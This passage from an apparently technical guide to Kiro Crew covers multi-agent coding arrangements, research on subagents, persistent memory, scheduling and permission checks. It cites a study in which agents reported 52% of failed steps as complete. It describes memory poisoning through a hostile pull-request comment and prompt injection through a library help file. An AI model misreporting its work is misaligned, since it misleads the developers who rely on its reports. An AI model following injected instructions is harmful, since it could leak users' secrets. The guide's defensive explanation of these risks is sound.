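Models also have trouble tracing a problem back to its source in a long run. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested them as judges of other agents' work, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by about 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of the records. Crew's reviewer has an easier job because it reads one step's change at a time. The drawback is that by step 9, a wrong decision from step 2 may look consistent with the rest of the code.

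Early mistakes are common. Opus 5.5 had made no mistakes in 54.7% of its runs during the first fifth of a job, but in only 19.2% by the last fifth. For every model, this share fell most sharply between the first fifth and the second. This is a good reason to put the approval mark near the start of the spec, while the developer is still at the desk.

A failed run may look much like a successful one the next morning. In 52% of the failed steps in Zeng and colleagues' study, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Failed sessions also lasted about as long as successful ones, so duration doesn't help tell them apart. Crew's warning about inactivity won't help if the agent keeps repeating itself. In one of Desai and colleagues' runs, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

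The run's history is more useful. Crew records how many times it changed the plan, and each commit shows what a step did to the code. If the plan changed twice, the developer should start reading at the first commit, because the last few may be careful work built on an early mistake.

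## Dividing work among several agents

The Task Runner takes one written task through a series of steps. For work that splits into parts, Kiro Crew has four other arrangements: separate conversations, subagents, workflows and conductor mode. They differ mainly in who or what divides the work, which can be the developer, an agent during a conversation, a script, or an agent that manages the others.

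### Separate conversations

The simplest arrangement is to open several chats and give each one a job. The developer with the 15 services might upgrade the payments service in one chat and investigate a slow report in another. Each agent sees its own chat and the stored memory, and answers in that chat. This works well for mostly unrelated jobs, as long as one person can follow all the chats.

A single chat can also handle several jobs. Normally, new messages wait in a queue while the agent is busy. Crew Mode, added in version 0.3.0, runs each independent topic in its own sub-session, so a quick question doesn't have to wait for a slow test run (Kiro, *Crew Mode, a Built-in Agent Browser, and Wider Platform Support*). The switch, called Crewmates, is under Settings → Developer → Feature Previews.

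### Subagents

The developer can ask a session to start subagents, for example with "Check all 15 services in parallel and list the ones that set their own timeout." The agent can also split the work without being asked.

According to Kiro's guide of 30 September 2026, each subagent starts with the developer's preferences, lessons and project context, but not the parent agent's current conversation. The parent therefore has to include everything else the subagent needs in the assignment. For example, if the developer mentioned a 3-second timeout earlier in the conversation, the parent has to repeat it there.

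When a subagent finishes, its result goes straight into the parent's conversation. If the result is long, the parent gets a summary instead. Crew keeps the full transcript for about an hour, so users have about that long to check the summary against it.

Crew usually refuses to start just one subagent, because handing over a single task adds a step without saving time. To start one anyway, the parent agent has to give a reason, such as needing a reviewer that hasn't seen its reasoning or having other work to do in the meantime. Crew doesn't verify the reason and records it only as the model's claim.

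The number of subagents that can run at once depends on the computer's free memory and processor. When memory is short, Crew refuses to start new ones, and Kiro advises agents to do less in parallel rather than keep trying. Subagents can start subagents of their own, and Kiro's guide gives no limit on this nesting. A developer worried about cost can forbid it in the request, although the model might not follow that instruction. Subagents inherit the parent session's approval setting.

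### Workflows

A workflow is a Python script that fixes in advance which agents run, in what order, and who checks their work. The developer rarely has to write the Python. According to Kiro's *Workflows*, updated on 18 November 2026, an agent usually writes the script from a description, and the developer reads, adjusts and runs it. An invented request for the library upgrade might be:

```
Write a workflow for the repositories listed in services.txt.
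For each repository, in parallel, one agent lists every place that
sets a timeout. A second agent makes its own list without seeing
the first. A third compares the two lists and checks every
difference in the code.
At the end, one agent merges the results into a single table.
```

This request uses all three patterns Kiro describes. The script runs the same stages on many repositories at once (fan-out), passes each stage's output to the next (a pipeline), and has a separate agent check the result (judge-and-verify). Each worker sees what the script passes to it.

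A workflow is useful when a job will recur or a check must not be skipped. An agent managing a conversation might fail to request a review, but a script will start the reviewer every time, though the reviewer can still do a poor job. Since version 0.13.0, each agent step can run on its own harness, so Codex could review code that Claude Code wrote and would be less likely to share Claude Code's misreadings.

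The developer can save a workflow in a library, run it in any session by typing `/workflow` and its name, and return to an earlier version. An optional app, enabled with `kirocrew app enable workflows`, checks a script before it runs and shows each stage's progress. Kiro gives no maximum number of agents or stages. Workflows use the same background agents as ordinary chats, so the computer's capacity presumably limits them too.

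### Conductor mode

In conductor mode, one agent, the conductor, plans the work, assigns it to other agents and checks what they produce. It first breaks the goal into items and starts a session for each. When a session finishes, the conductor compares the result with that item's acceptance criteria and decides whether to send a follow-up message, try again or finish.

For the library upgrade, the conductor might create 15 items, each requiring passing tests and an open pull request. If the upgrade fails for the inventory service because another of its libraries needs the old version, the conductor can re-plan that item and leave the other 14 alone. A workflow could do this only if its script already allowed for the problem. Conductor mode therefore suits a large goal with clear parts but unpredictable difficulties.

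Version 0.13.0, from November 2026, made conductor mode available in every standard build through a switch in each new chat. Kiro doesn't offer it in the LTS edition for organisations. A "Pause all" button stops every worker, including those in "sub-teams", so workers can evidently have teams of their own. Kiro doesn't say how many levels of teams Crew allows.

This arrangement has a weakness because the same agent may write the acceptance criteria and judge whether the work meets them. If it omits the timeout from the criteria, all 15 upgrades can pass with the wrong timeout. The developer should read the criteria before the workers have done much work.

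| Arrangement | Who divides the work | What a worker sees | Where results go | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | The developer | Its own chat and stored memory | The same chat | Four hours per chat turn |
| Subagents | The parent agent, often at the developer's request | Its assignment and stored memory | The parent's conversation | Three hours or 1,000 tool calls each; number at once depends on the computer |
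| Workflow | The script | What the script passes to it | The next stage | No stated number of agents or stages |
| Conductor mode | The conductor | Its assignment and follow-up messages | The conductor, which checks them | No stated number of workers or levels |

### Separate working copies

Agents with separate contexts may still share the same files. If two agents edit the payments service in the same folder, one can overwrite the other's work. One can also run the tests while the other is halfway through a change, then waste an hour on a failure it didn't cause.

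The usual solution is a Git worktree. Claude Code's documentation describes it as a separate working directory with its own files and branch that shares the repository's history. This command creates one for an agent working on refunds:

```
git worktree add ../payments-refunds -b refunds
```

Kiro's guide to subagents describes their separate contexts but doesn't mention separate copies of the files, so a developer who wants several agents to edit one repository should ask for a separate worktree for each. The 15 services are easier to divide among agents because each already has its own repository.

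Giving each agent its own worktree only postpones conflicts between their changes until merging. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends worktrees because ordinary tools can detect the conflicts at that stage. In a shared folder, one agent can damage another's work without anyone noticing.

Git detects a conflict when two branches change the same or neighbouring lines, but it doesn't check whether the combined code works. Suppose the refunds agent changes a shared function to take the timeout in milliseconds instead of seconds. In another file, the invoices agent adds a call that sets the timeout to 3. Git merges the branches and reports no conflict, but the invoice code now waits only three milliseconds for the bank to reply. Both agents' tests passed because neither worktree contained both changes. Someone has to run the full tests again after every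 merge.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure. The researchers gave two agents different features to add to the same project, in 652 combinations. The agents worked in separate copies of the project and could message each other. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

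Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of these tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly improve the success rate. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Those models are now more than a year old, and the pairs had no lead agent to inspect both sets of changes, as a conductor could. The result is most relevant to a developer who runs two chats on the same code and hopes the agents will coordinate on their own. Planning at the start seemed to reduce conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs where the agents sent a plan in the first turn and 51.5% of the others.

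Agents in separate worktrees also share everything outside the repository, so two agents testing against the same local database can spoil each other's results.

### How much time four agents might save

As an illustration, suppose a job would take one agent 12 hours. Four of those hours go to work that has to come first, such as the design. Four agents can share the other eight hours of work equally, and merging their results takes one more hour. The job then takes 4 + 8 ÷ 4 + 1 = 7 hours.

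Merging increases the work from 12 to 13 agent-hours. Each of the four agents also has to read the code and instructions before it starts. If this reading uses as many tokens per agent as half an hour of ordinary work, the total comes to 15 hours' worth of tokens. The developer saves five hours but pays 25% more for tokens than with one agent.

Adding more agents soon stops helping, especially if each one also adds to the merging:

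| Agents | Total time if merging takes 1 hour | Total time if merging takes 15 minutes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 4 | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 hours | 7 hours |
| 16 | 5.5 hours | 8.5 hours |

Even if merging always takes one hour, the job can't be finished in less than five hours, however many agents work on it. If each agent adds 15 minutes of merging, five or six agents are best, and 16 are no faster than two. An uneven split also slows the job. If one of the four agents gets half of the shared work, the others have to wait for it, and the job takes nine hours instead of seven.

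### Small gains at several times the cost

The example assumes that four agents do the work as well as one and waste little effort. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without subagents, in harnesses including Codex and Claude Code but not Crew.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) gave Codex 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, an agent writes a Python library from a written description. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. The main agent decided whether to use subagents, up to 20 at once, and hidden tests scored the finished software.

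| Model and benchmark | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 → $11.56 | 27 → 19 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 → $18.32 | 39 → 40 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 → $5.52 | 18 → 24 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 → $14.30 | 61 → 52 min |

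(All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.)

Subagents raised the average score every time, but only slightly, and a developer running a single job couldn't count on an improvement. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, a second comparison reversed the result of the first. With GPT-6.1 Sol, one task accounted for more than half the gain.

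At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well as a team. Teams that used a cheaper model for the subagents scored below a single agent on both benchmarks.

In a smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, subagents raised the score on ten ProgramBench tasks from 90.7% to 95.5% at about three times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the score fell from 94.4% to 90.5% with subagents, mostly because the team left out some code on one task.

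### Which jobs benefit

The size of the job makes a large difference. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran 354 tasks with subagents turned on and off in three harnesses: Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). The shortest tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes one problem in an existing project. The longest came from LoopsBench, where it works through a series of development tasks that depend on each other. These are the shares of tasks that each harness fully solved:

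| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, one agent | SWE-bench Verified, with subagents | LoopsBench, one agent | LoopsBench, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.0% | 71.0% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Code | 83.0% | 59.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Kimi Code | 77.0% | 59.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Splitting up small repairs seriously hurt performance in two of the three harnesses. The gains on LoopsBench are less certain because the test used only 28 tasks, of which Claude Code went from solving two to solving six. The share of tests passed also rose for all three harnesses, by about 3 to 6 percentage points.

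Across all the tasks, runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as runs without them, depending on the harness. They also took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of harness and benchmark. Among tasks solved both with and without subagents, subagents cut the time by at least a fifth in only 12.6% of cases, so the five hours saved in the example above are closer to a best case than a typical result.

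The harness also affects how many subagents a developer pays for. On the hardest LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code started an average of 134 per task. Codex rarely had more than a few running at once.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for a general rule by comparing one agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make the comparison fair, they gave each team the same total number of working rounds as the single agent.

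On financial research, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately. On a Minecraft planning task where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. On SWE-bench Verified, one agent solved 52.2% of tasks on average and the teams solved between 44.4% and 51.1%, but each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

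Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. I would not base a decision on that number. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the statistical effect behind the rule disappears under a stricter test.

 Kim and colleagues themselves offer it only as a practical guide.

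Yang and Shi also tried the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations, giving teams and single agents the same limit on the tokens they could write. The teams scored 28 percentage points lower than single agents on average. They scored lower even in the two cases where a single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a benefit from using a team. The team's planner couldn't see the descriptions of the tools, which may have handicapped it. For a coding job, it is more useful to ask whether the parts depend on each other than whether one agent would pass some threshold.

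### Getting the benefit with fewer agents

Subagents help partly by adding extra checking, which a single agent can also do. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped as soon as its own checks passed, even though many hidden tests still failed. Allowing subagents raised the average score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Telling the single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing code raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%.

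A few tasks produced most of that 6.7-point gain, and the median gain was 1.3 points. The instruction didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked for longer before stopping. Subagents added only 2.8 points with that model, so their advantage may keep shrinking as models improve. In the payments service, the recorded answers behind `make replay` serve the same purpose as the original program, and the developer can tell a single agent to use them from the start.

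Subagents also start with an empty conversation. Lyu and colleagues copied a single agent whose progress had slowed after many hours, then let one copy continue its conversation and ran another in a series of fresh sessions. The copy with fresh sessions improved the code faster during the first hour in all six comparisons, although it ended clearly ahead in only one. The Task Runner already opens a fresh session for each step, so its users may get some of this benefit without a team.

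If a developer wants to use a team of agents, planning may be the best work to divide among them. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested a lead agent with workers on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The teams beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most took longer. A lead that used workers only to explore and plan, then wrote the code itself, did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost.

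Cheap models were useful for planning too. A strong lead with cheap planners achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the cheap models wrote code instead, the team did worse than the lead alone. Adding more than four coders helped little, partly because the lead had more files to fit together.

Planning helped so much in this test because the agents had to discover what the program did. On Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 tasks that come with the file layout and tests, dividing the coding among agents worked best. The library upgrade becomes more like Commit0-Lite once someone has finished the first service and knows what has to change.

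Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. This may be because Samway and colleagues' single agents made only about 20 tool calls per task, so they may have stopped too early even on easy work.

### How teams fail

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 of their runs that used subagents and found coordination failures in 650. About a third of the failures involved shared files or a shared environment, including 120 cases where agents overwrote files they were supposed to hand in. In another 154 cases, the main agent spread the work so widely that the run used up its budget.

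One of these runs shows how waiting for every subagent can ruin a job. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool with many small commands. After 17.5 minutes, it gave the commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Two reported back before time ran out. The main agent never tested the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests. A developer using Crew may have more time, but should still ask the main agent to use each result as it arrives.

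Teams can also leave out work that lies between two assignments. In another run, five subagents received the parsers, utilities, documentation and other parts of a library, but nobody received its core module. Lyu and colleagues saw a subtler case in a rebuilt interpreter for the Lua programming language. The main agent wrote the core and gave each standard library to a subagent, but no agent provided the access to the core that two of the libraries needed. That gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the team failed and the single agent passed.

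A good assignment therefore covers the boundaries as well as the task. This invented one is for the inventory service:

```
Upgrade http-client from 2.8 to 3.1 in the inventory service only.
Work in ../inventory-upgrade, on the branch http-client-3.

Keep every timeout at its present length. Version 2.8 counts in
seconds and version 3.1 in milliseconds.

Another agent owns the shared-config repository. If you need a
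change there, stop and describe it. Do not make it yourself.

Run `make test` before you report. Give the branch name, the test
results and anything you were unsure about.
```

The line about milliseconds prevents the mistake from the merging example, and the line about shared configuration assigns an owner to a change between services. The parent still has to run new tests on the combined result. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the main agent added an error check that rejected every program containing an import line. It then ran 27 tests but missed the problem because they all used one-line programs.

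### Fifty agents for one engineer

Kiro's own engineers use far more agents than these results seem to justify. In *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says one engineer on her team might have as many as 50 running at once. Some agents plan or write code, while others review it, fix problems or open pull requests.

Kam says this takes more planning than before. Engineers have to decide how to split the work and document the team's conventions so that agents don't get in each other's way. Without that preparation, she says, an agent can produce something that works well for its own part but is "not great for everyone else".

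She gives a maximum rather than an average, and no comparison with engineers who run fewer agents. She also doesn't say how many of the 50 work on the same job. The studies measured teams building one piece of software, where every part had to fit. Fifty agents spread over many separate changes would have much less to merge, so her account and the studies could both be right.

The 15-service upgrade is closer to a set of separate changes, since each service has its own repository and tests. The developer could start with one agent on one service, review its pull request, and add what they learned to the assignment. Conductor mode could then give the other 14 services to a few workers at a time, so the developer can stop if the first results repeat a mistake.

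## Keeping work going across days

Upgrading 15 services will probably take several days, and every agent that joins the job starts with an empty conversation. Kiro Crew makes up for this by saving notes on the Gateway's machine and adding them to the context of later sessions. This doesn't change the model itself, so the notes use tokens each time they are added, and the model can still fail to follow them.

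### What Crew remembers

In August 2026, Crew kept six kinds of notes, according to Kiro's *Memory*:

| Notes | What they hold | When Crew updates them | Most they add to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | How the developer likes to work | Every 30 messages | 4,250 characters |
| Projects | Current branches, packages and their status | Every 30 messages | 6,400 characters |
| History | Daily summaries | After three idle hours | 26,600 characters |
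| Facts | Single items, such as a server's address | Every 30 messages | 12,000 characters |
| Past events | Short descriptions, such as how an agent fixed a bug | After three idle hours | 3,000 characters per message |
| Lessons | Corrections | At once, or after three idle hours | 37,250 characters |

Past events are the only notes Crew looks up again for each message, and it adds at most eight that seem relevant. The other five kinds of notes go into every new session. If all five are full, they total 86,500 characters, or roughly 22,000 tokens, before the developer has typed anything.

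Crew keeps less detail about past work as it ages. It keeps full entries for 13 days. Up to day 60 it keeps only the first entry of each day and a count of the rest, and up to day 180 only the date and the count. After that, the summaries no longer enter the context, and Crew deletes them after a year. If the developer decides how to handle timeouts after another job has produced that day's first entry, the decision will be missing from the summaries two weeks later. A decision that has to last belongs in a lesson or in the repository's steering files.

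Crew ranks past events with a formula:

```
score = similarity × (0.7 + 0.3 × importance) × e^(−0.03 × days)
```

Similarity measures how close the event is to the current message. The last factor halves the score about every 23 days. Importance raises the score by the same proportion at every age, although Kiro writes that important events fade more slowly. An event of importance 1 scores the same as an equally similar event of importance 0 that is 12 days newer.

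### One correction, from the chat to the next morning

Suppose an agent working on the company's website installs JavaScript libraries with npm, and the developer replies "use pnpm, not npm", a correction Kiro gives as an example on Crew's product page. Both programs do the same job, but mixing them can leave a project with conflicting records of its libraries.

If the developer adds "remember" to a correction, the agent calls a tool named `learn_add` and Crew saves the lesson at once. The agent may also recognise the correction and call the tool even without that word. Otherwise, Crew looks for corrections when it summarises the conversation, after three idle hours. A session that starts before then could still use npm.

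Crew then compares the new lesson with the old ones, and replaces an old lesson if more than half of the keywords overlap. This removes outdated versions of a rule, but could also remove a rule that still applies. For example, "run payments website tests with pnpm" and "run payments installer tests with npm" share three of their five main words, so the second might replace the first.

Crew stores the lesson in a database and gives it the highest confidence rating. The product page describes lessons as Markdown files, but the August documentation describes them as database records, so the dashboard is a better place to look for them than the file system.

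Crew can search the database by both meaning and keyword. A local embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Meaning counts for 60% of a result's score and keywords for 40%. For example, "How do we install dependencies?" shares no words with the pnpm lesson. If the lesson scores 0.8 for meaning and 0 for keywords, its total is 0.48. A note about how to install the office printer might score 0.3 for meaning and 0.5 for keywords, for a total of 0.38, so the lesson comes first. Kiro's *Quick start* explains that after installation, Crew searches by keyword alone until the embedding model has downloaded. During that time, a search for this question would miss the lesson.

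Crew adds all lessons, up to a limit of 50, to a new session without relying on this search. They appear under the heading "Learned corrections", with an instruction to always follow them. The website agent therefore has "use pnpm, not npm" in its context the next morning before it installs anything. If a lesson conflicts with another kind of note, the lesson takes priority.

For a rule this simple, a test would be more reliable. According to course slides from UT Austin, instructions loaded at the start use tokens in every session, while rules enforced by code or tests take up no context. A test could fail whenever npm's record file, `package-lock.json`, appears in the repository. It would catch the mistake whether an agent had ignored the lesson or a colleague had never seen it.

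### Changing or deleting what Crew has stored

These commands list the lessons, add one and remove it:

```
kirocrew learn list
kirocrew learn add "use pnpm, not npm" --category tool
kirocrew learn remove "use pnpm"
```

Developers can also edit lessons in the dashboard. The Audit tab in its memory settings shows when Crew created or changed each entry. These times help developers trace a strange entry to the conversation that produced it.

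Removing a lesson may leave traces elsewhere, since the preferences file or a daily summary could also mention pnpm. Manual edits to the preferences file may not last, because Crew rewrites the whole file every 30 messages. Restoring an old `kirocrew snapshot` backup could bring the lesson back.

A developer can limit where a lesson applies. The August README describes a correction as a lesson for one workspace, so the pnpm rule need not reach another project that uses npm. *AWS Launches Shared Kiro Crew for Coding Teams* (Lojo, 2026) reports that colleagues who share a crew can reuse its review rules. A mistaken rule could therefore affect more than one person.

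Kiro offers three memory modes for new dashboard chats. Persistent, the default, reads and saves memory. Incognito reads memory but saves nothing, and Temporary neither reads nor saves memory. Temporary is a good choice for experiments, when odd decisions made in the chat shouldn't influence later work.

### Skills from repeated work

A lesson usually holds one rule, while a skill holds a whole procedure. By the third service, the developer may have explained the library upgrade three times. Crew can turn a repeated pattern into a skill, or the developer can write one. This is an invented example:

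```
---
name: upgrade-http-client
description: Moves one service from http-client 2.8 to 3.1
always: false
---
1. Run `make test` and `make replay` on 2.8. Save the results.
2. Change the version and multiply every timeout by 1,000.
3. Run both commands again. Stop if any recorded answer differs.
```

According to Kiro's *Skills* (25 September 2026), an agent by default sees only an index of each skill's name, description and location, and opens the file when it needs it. If the description is vague, the agent may not open a skill that would help. With `always: true`, Crew would add the skill's full text to every eligible session, even those unrelated to the upgrade.

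Kiro's template also has a `triggers` line that lists words that should load the skill automatically. In September the line had no effect on a standard installation, because the setting `skills.max_triggered` was 0.

Developers can also import skills from public GitHub repositories. Crew keeps the version it imported, so the original author can't change the instructions unnoticed. An agent can read a skill from the registry, but a person has to install it.

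### When memory is wrong

Lessons remain in use even after older history has faded. Suppose the developer once taught Crew that "http-client timeouts are in seconds", which was true of version 2.8 but not of 3.1. After the upgrade, every new session still starts with the old lesson and an instruction to follow it. An agent that adds a call to the bank may then set a timeout a thousand times too short. Crew could repeat the mistake in all 15 services, and a reviewing agent that has the same lesson may approve it each time.

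Naming the version in the lesson ("http-client 2.8 counts timeouts in seconds") would make the mistake less likely. Reading through the list after every major upgrade also helps, and it doesn't take long with at most 50 lessons.

Crew can also store mistakes on its own, because it draws lessons from failed tasks and facts from ordinary conversations. If the test database is down for an hour, an agent might conclude that the refund tests are unreliable, and later agents might then ignore a real failure. Crew rejects facts from a model when their confidence rating is below 0.8, but a wrong fact rated 0.8 or higher can still get through. Facts that the user states explicitly always take precedence.

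Hostile text is more dangerous because an attacker can choose what it says. For example, someone could comment on a public pull request that the project now uploads its test logs to an outside address. If an agent summarises the discussion, Crew might save that claim as a fact about the project. The false claim could then reach sessions that never opened the pull request, even after a moderator has deleted the comment. After a 2026 flaw in Ruflo, another tool for coordinating AI agents, altered memory could remain even once the software was fixed.

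Crew is partly protected in the Slack channels it observes because it records messages only from its owner and approved users. This doesn't cover text that an approved user pastes in or that an agent finds on a web page. A Temporary chat is safer for reading strangers' text because it doesn't save the text to memory or give the agent existing memories to reveal. Someone who suspects an attack can check the Audit tab for new entries. If they restore a backup from before the attack, replacing the current memory is safer than merging the two, which could keep the false entry.

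### Whether memory improves the work

Kiro's documentation gives no figures comparing Crew's results with and without memory. Other developers of coding agents also think memory is worth having. GitHub (2026) built a shared memory for its Copilot agents so that they wouldn't start from scratch each session. AWS is more cautious, though its view is a judgement rather than a measured result. *Memory*, part of the documentation for one of AWS's sample projects, says that a well-written instruction file in the repository often helps more than a separate memory system, and that memory is more useful for what the repository lacks, such as reviewers' preferences and the results of earlier runs.

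Memory may also do some harm. A fresh session normally clears the earlier mistakes that lead a model to make new ones, but memory can bring a wrong conclusion back.

A team can test whether memory helps on its own code. It could give each of ten small tasks to both a Persistent chat and a Temporary chat, starting from the same commit, and count the tasks solved, the corrections needed and the credits used. Ten tasks can show only a large effect. If the two chats differ on four tasks, the one with memory would do better on all four by luck alone one time in 16.

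### Starting work without a person

Memory lets an agent pick up earlier work, but something still has to start the agent. Kiro's *Cron & scheduling*, updated on 11 November 2026, describes several ways to do this, and they differ in whether they use a model:

| What starts the work | When it happens | Does it call a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed job with a prompt | At set times or intervals | Yes, on every run |
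| Timed job with a script or command | At set times or intervals | No |
| Heartbeat | Crew checks every 60 seconds and reports changes | Kiro doesn't say whether each check does |
| Webhook | When another system sends a message | Yes |
| Bot | On the Bot's own schedule | Yes, when the agent runs |

An unattended job can run hundreds of times before anyone looks at the bill. A disk-space check scheduled every ten minutes runs 1,008 times a week, and a one-line command can do it without using any credits. Kiro recommends scripts for checks that need no judgement and supplies a skill that examines past runs and suggests which jobs could become scripts.

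Heartbeats suit requests such as "watch this pull request and tell me when comments arrive". Crew checks 1,440 times a day and removes the task once the condition is met. If every check called a model and used two credits, one heartbeat would use 2,880 credits a day, more than the Pro+ plan includes for a month, so the credit balance is worth watching for the first hour.

A webhook is a message that one program sends to another when something happens, such as a failed build. The sender has to include a secret token that Crew issued. Crew accepts up to six webhook sessions at a time and stops each after ten minutes unless the sender asks for longer, up to about an hour. In November, webhooks were still a preview feature that users had to switch on. Unlike Slack messages, webhooks require the sender to be able to reach the Gateway, which is difficult if the Gateway runs on a laptop.

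For monitoring inside an open chat, Crew has Autonudge, which resends the developer's instructions to the agent whenever the chat has been idle for a set time. Scheduled jobs, by contrast, can't use the blanket approval a developer has given in a chat.

### Bots with their own memory

A Bot has a schedule, a private memory, a workspace and its own permissions. In Kiro's demonstration, a Bot follows the issues in Crew's repository. It has a goal, three milestones, and daily, weekly and monthly check-ins. Because its memory is private, what it learns about sorting issues doesn't have to take up space in the context of an agent upgrading the payments service.

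Goals are a recent addition. In Kiro's *Agents*, updated on 11 November for version 0.11, the Goals tab was an empty placeholder, and the feature was apparently still called Mates. Anyone who wants to give a Bot a goal should first check that the tab works in their version.

Version 0.13.0 also changed how Bots report back. In 0.11, Crew could show a returning user a card with the state of the work, which it took from the Bot's records without calling a model. By 0.13.0, according to Kiro, the Bot first checks the files, deployments and tickets that the card mentions, and Crew skips the card if nothing has changed. This makes the Bot less likely to report a closed ticket as open, though the check probably uses some credits.

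### A weekday job compared with a four-hour heartbeat

Suppose the developer wants to know which pull requests are waiting for review. This command creates a job that runs at 9:00 from Monday to Friday:

```
kirocrew cron add "open-prs" \
  "List the pull requests waiting for my review, oldest first" \
  --cron "0 9 * * 1-5" --timezone "America/Los_Angeles"
```

If no time zone is set in the job or in Crew's main settings, Crew uses UTC, so a job set for 9:00 a.m. would run at 1:00 a.m. in Los Angeles in winter.

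The alternative is a Bot whose heartbeat runs every four hours, up to six times a day, as in one of Kiro's demonstrations. This is a separate setting from the 60-second heartbeat. The table below assumes two credits per run, which is a guess:

| Schedule | Runs per week | Credits in four weeks | Cost with plan credits | Longest wait for a new pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays at 9:00 | 5 | 40 | $0.80 | 3 days |
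| Weekdays at 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00 | 15 | 120 | $2.40 | 2 days 16 hours |
| Every four hours, every day | 42 | 336 | $6.72 | 4 hours |

If a colleague opens a pull request at 9:05 on Tuesday, the weekday job reports it at 9:00 on Wednesday. A heartbeat that runs every four hours from midnight finds it at noon on Tuesday. But only 10 of the heartbeat's 42 weekly runs fall between nine and five on weekdays. The other 32 are useful mainly if the agent can act on what it finds, for example by repairing a failed test. If a person has to read the list, three runs each weekday give most of the benefit for about a third of the cost.

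Two settings on the Schedule page can reduce the number of tokens a job uses. By default, a job continues the same session each time, so its context gradually fills with old lists of pull requests. Kiro recommends a fresh session for this kind of check, but each fresh session can load up to 22,000 tokens of memory, or about 900,000 tokens a week for 42 runs. The "Minimal context" option leaves out most of this memory. It presumably leaves out lessons too, so the prompt should include any rule the job needs.

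If the Gateway isn't running at 9:00, Crew skips that run and doesn't run it later. If the Gateway stops during a run, Crew may start the job again after the restart. Repeating a job that lists pull requests is harmless, but a job that posts comments could post them twice.

A better option than either schedule could be a script that checks for new pull requests every ten minutes without using a model, and sends a webhook to the Gateway on the same machine only when it finds one. With ten new pull requests a week, the agent would run 40 times in four weeks and use 80 credits. No pull request would wait much longer than ten minutes.

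## Limiting what the agents may do

An agent that starts work at 3 a.m., when nobody is awake to stop it if something goes wrong, has the same access as the account that runs Kiro Crew. On a developer's laptop, that usually includes the company's repositories, a few databases and the files where programs store passwords.

Some of the damage would be accidental. An agent clearing out old test data for the payments service might connect to the wrong database and delete customers' records. While looking for a bug, it might post a settings file, including the password, to a Slack thread.

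In a prompt-injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. These can work because they reach the model as text, just like the developer's request. For example, if the new version of http-client came with a help file instructing AI agents to send the project's settings to an outside address, the agent upgrading the payments service might do so. A user who approves each command could notice this one and reject it, but with approvals off it would run. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns users of a non-Amazon agent about this risk. ClawBeat's *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) says that security researchers reported a prompt-injection flaw in the separate Kiro editor in August 2026 that could expose private data, and that Amazon has since fixed it.

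### One command and eight checks

Kiro's *Security*, updated on 12 October 2026, lists eight checks that Crew applies to tool calls in a fixed order. Suppose the developer asks in Slack for a test run, and the agent requests the harmless command `make test`. Later it requests `git push origin main`, which would put its work directly into the shared branch.

1. Crew first checks who sent the message (the owner lock). In Slack it accepts only the owner's messages. Most other chat apps use a list of permitted people, and the web page requires a token. Crew drops anyone else's message without replying and records it. The lock can't stop hostile text that arrives in other ways.
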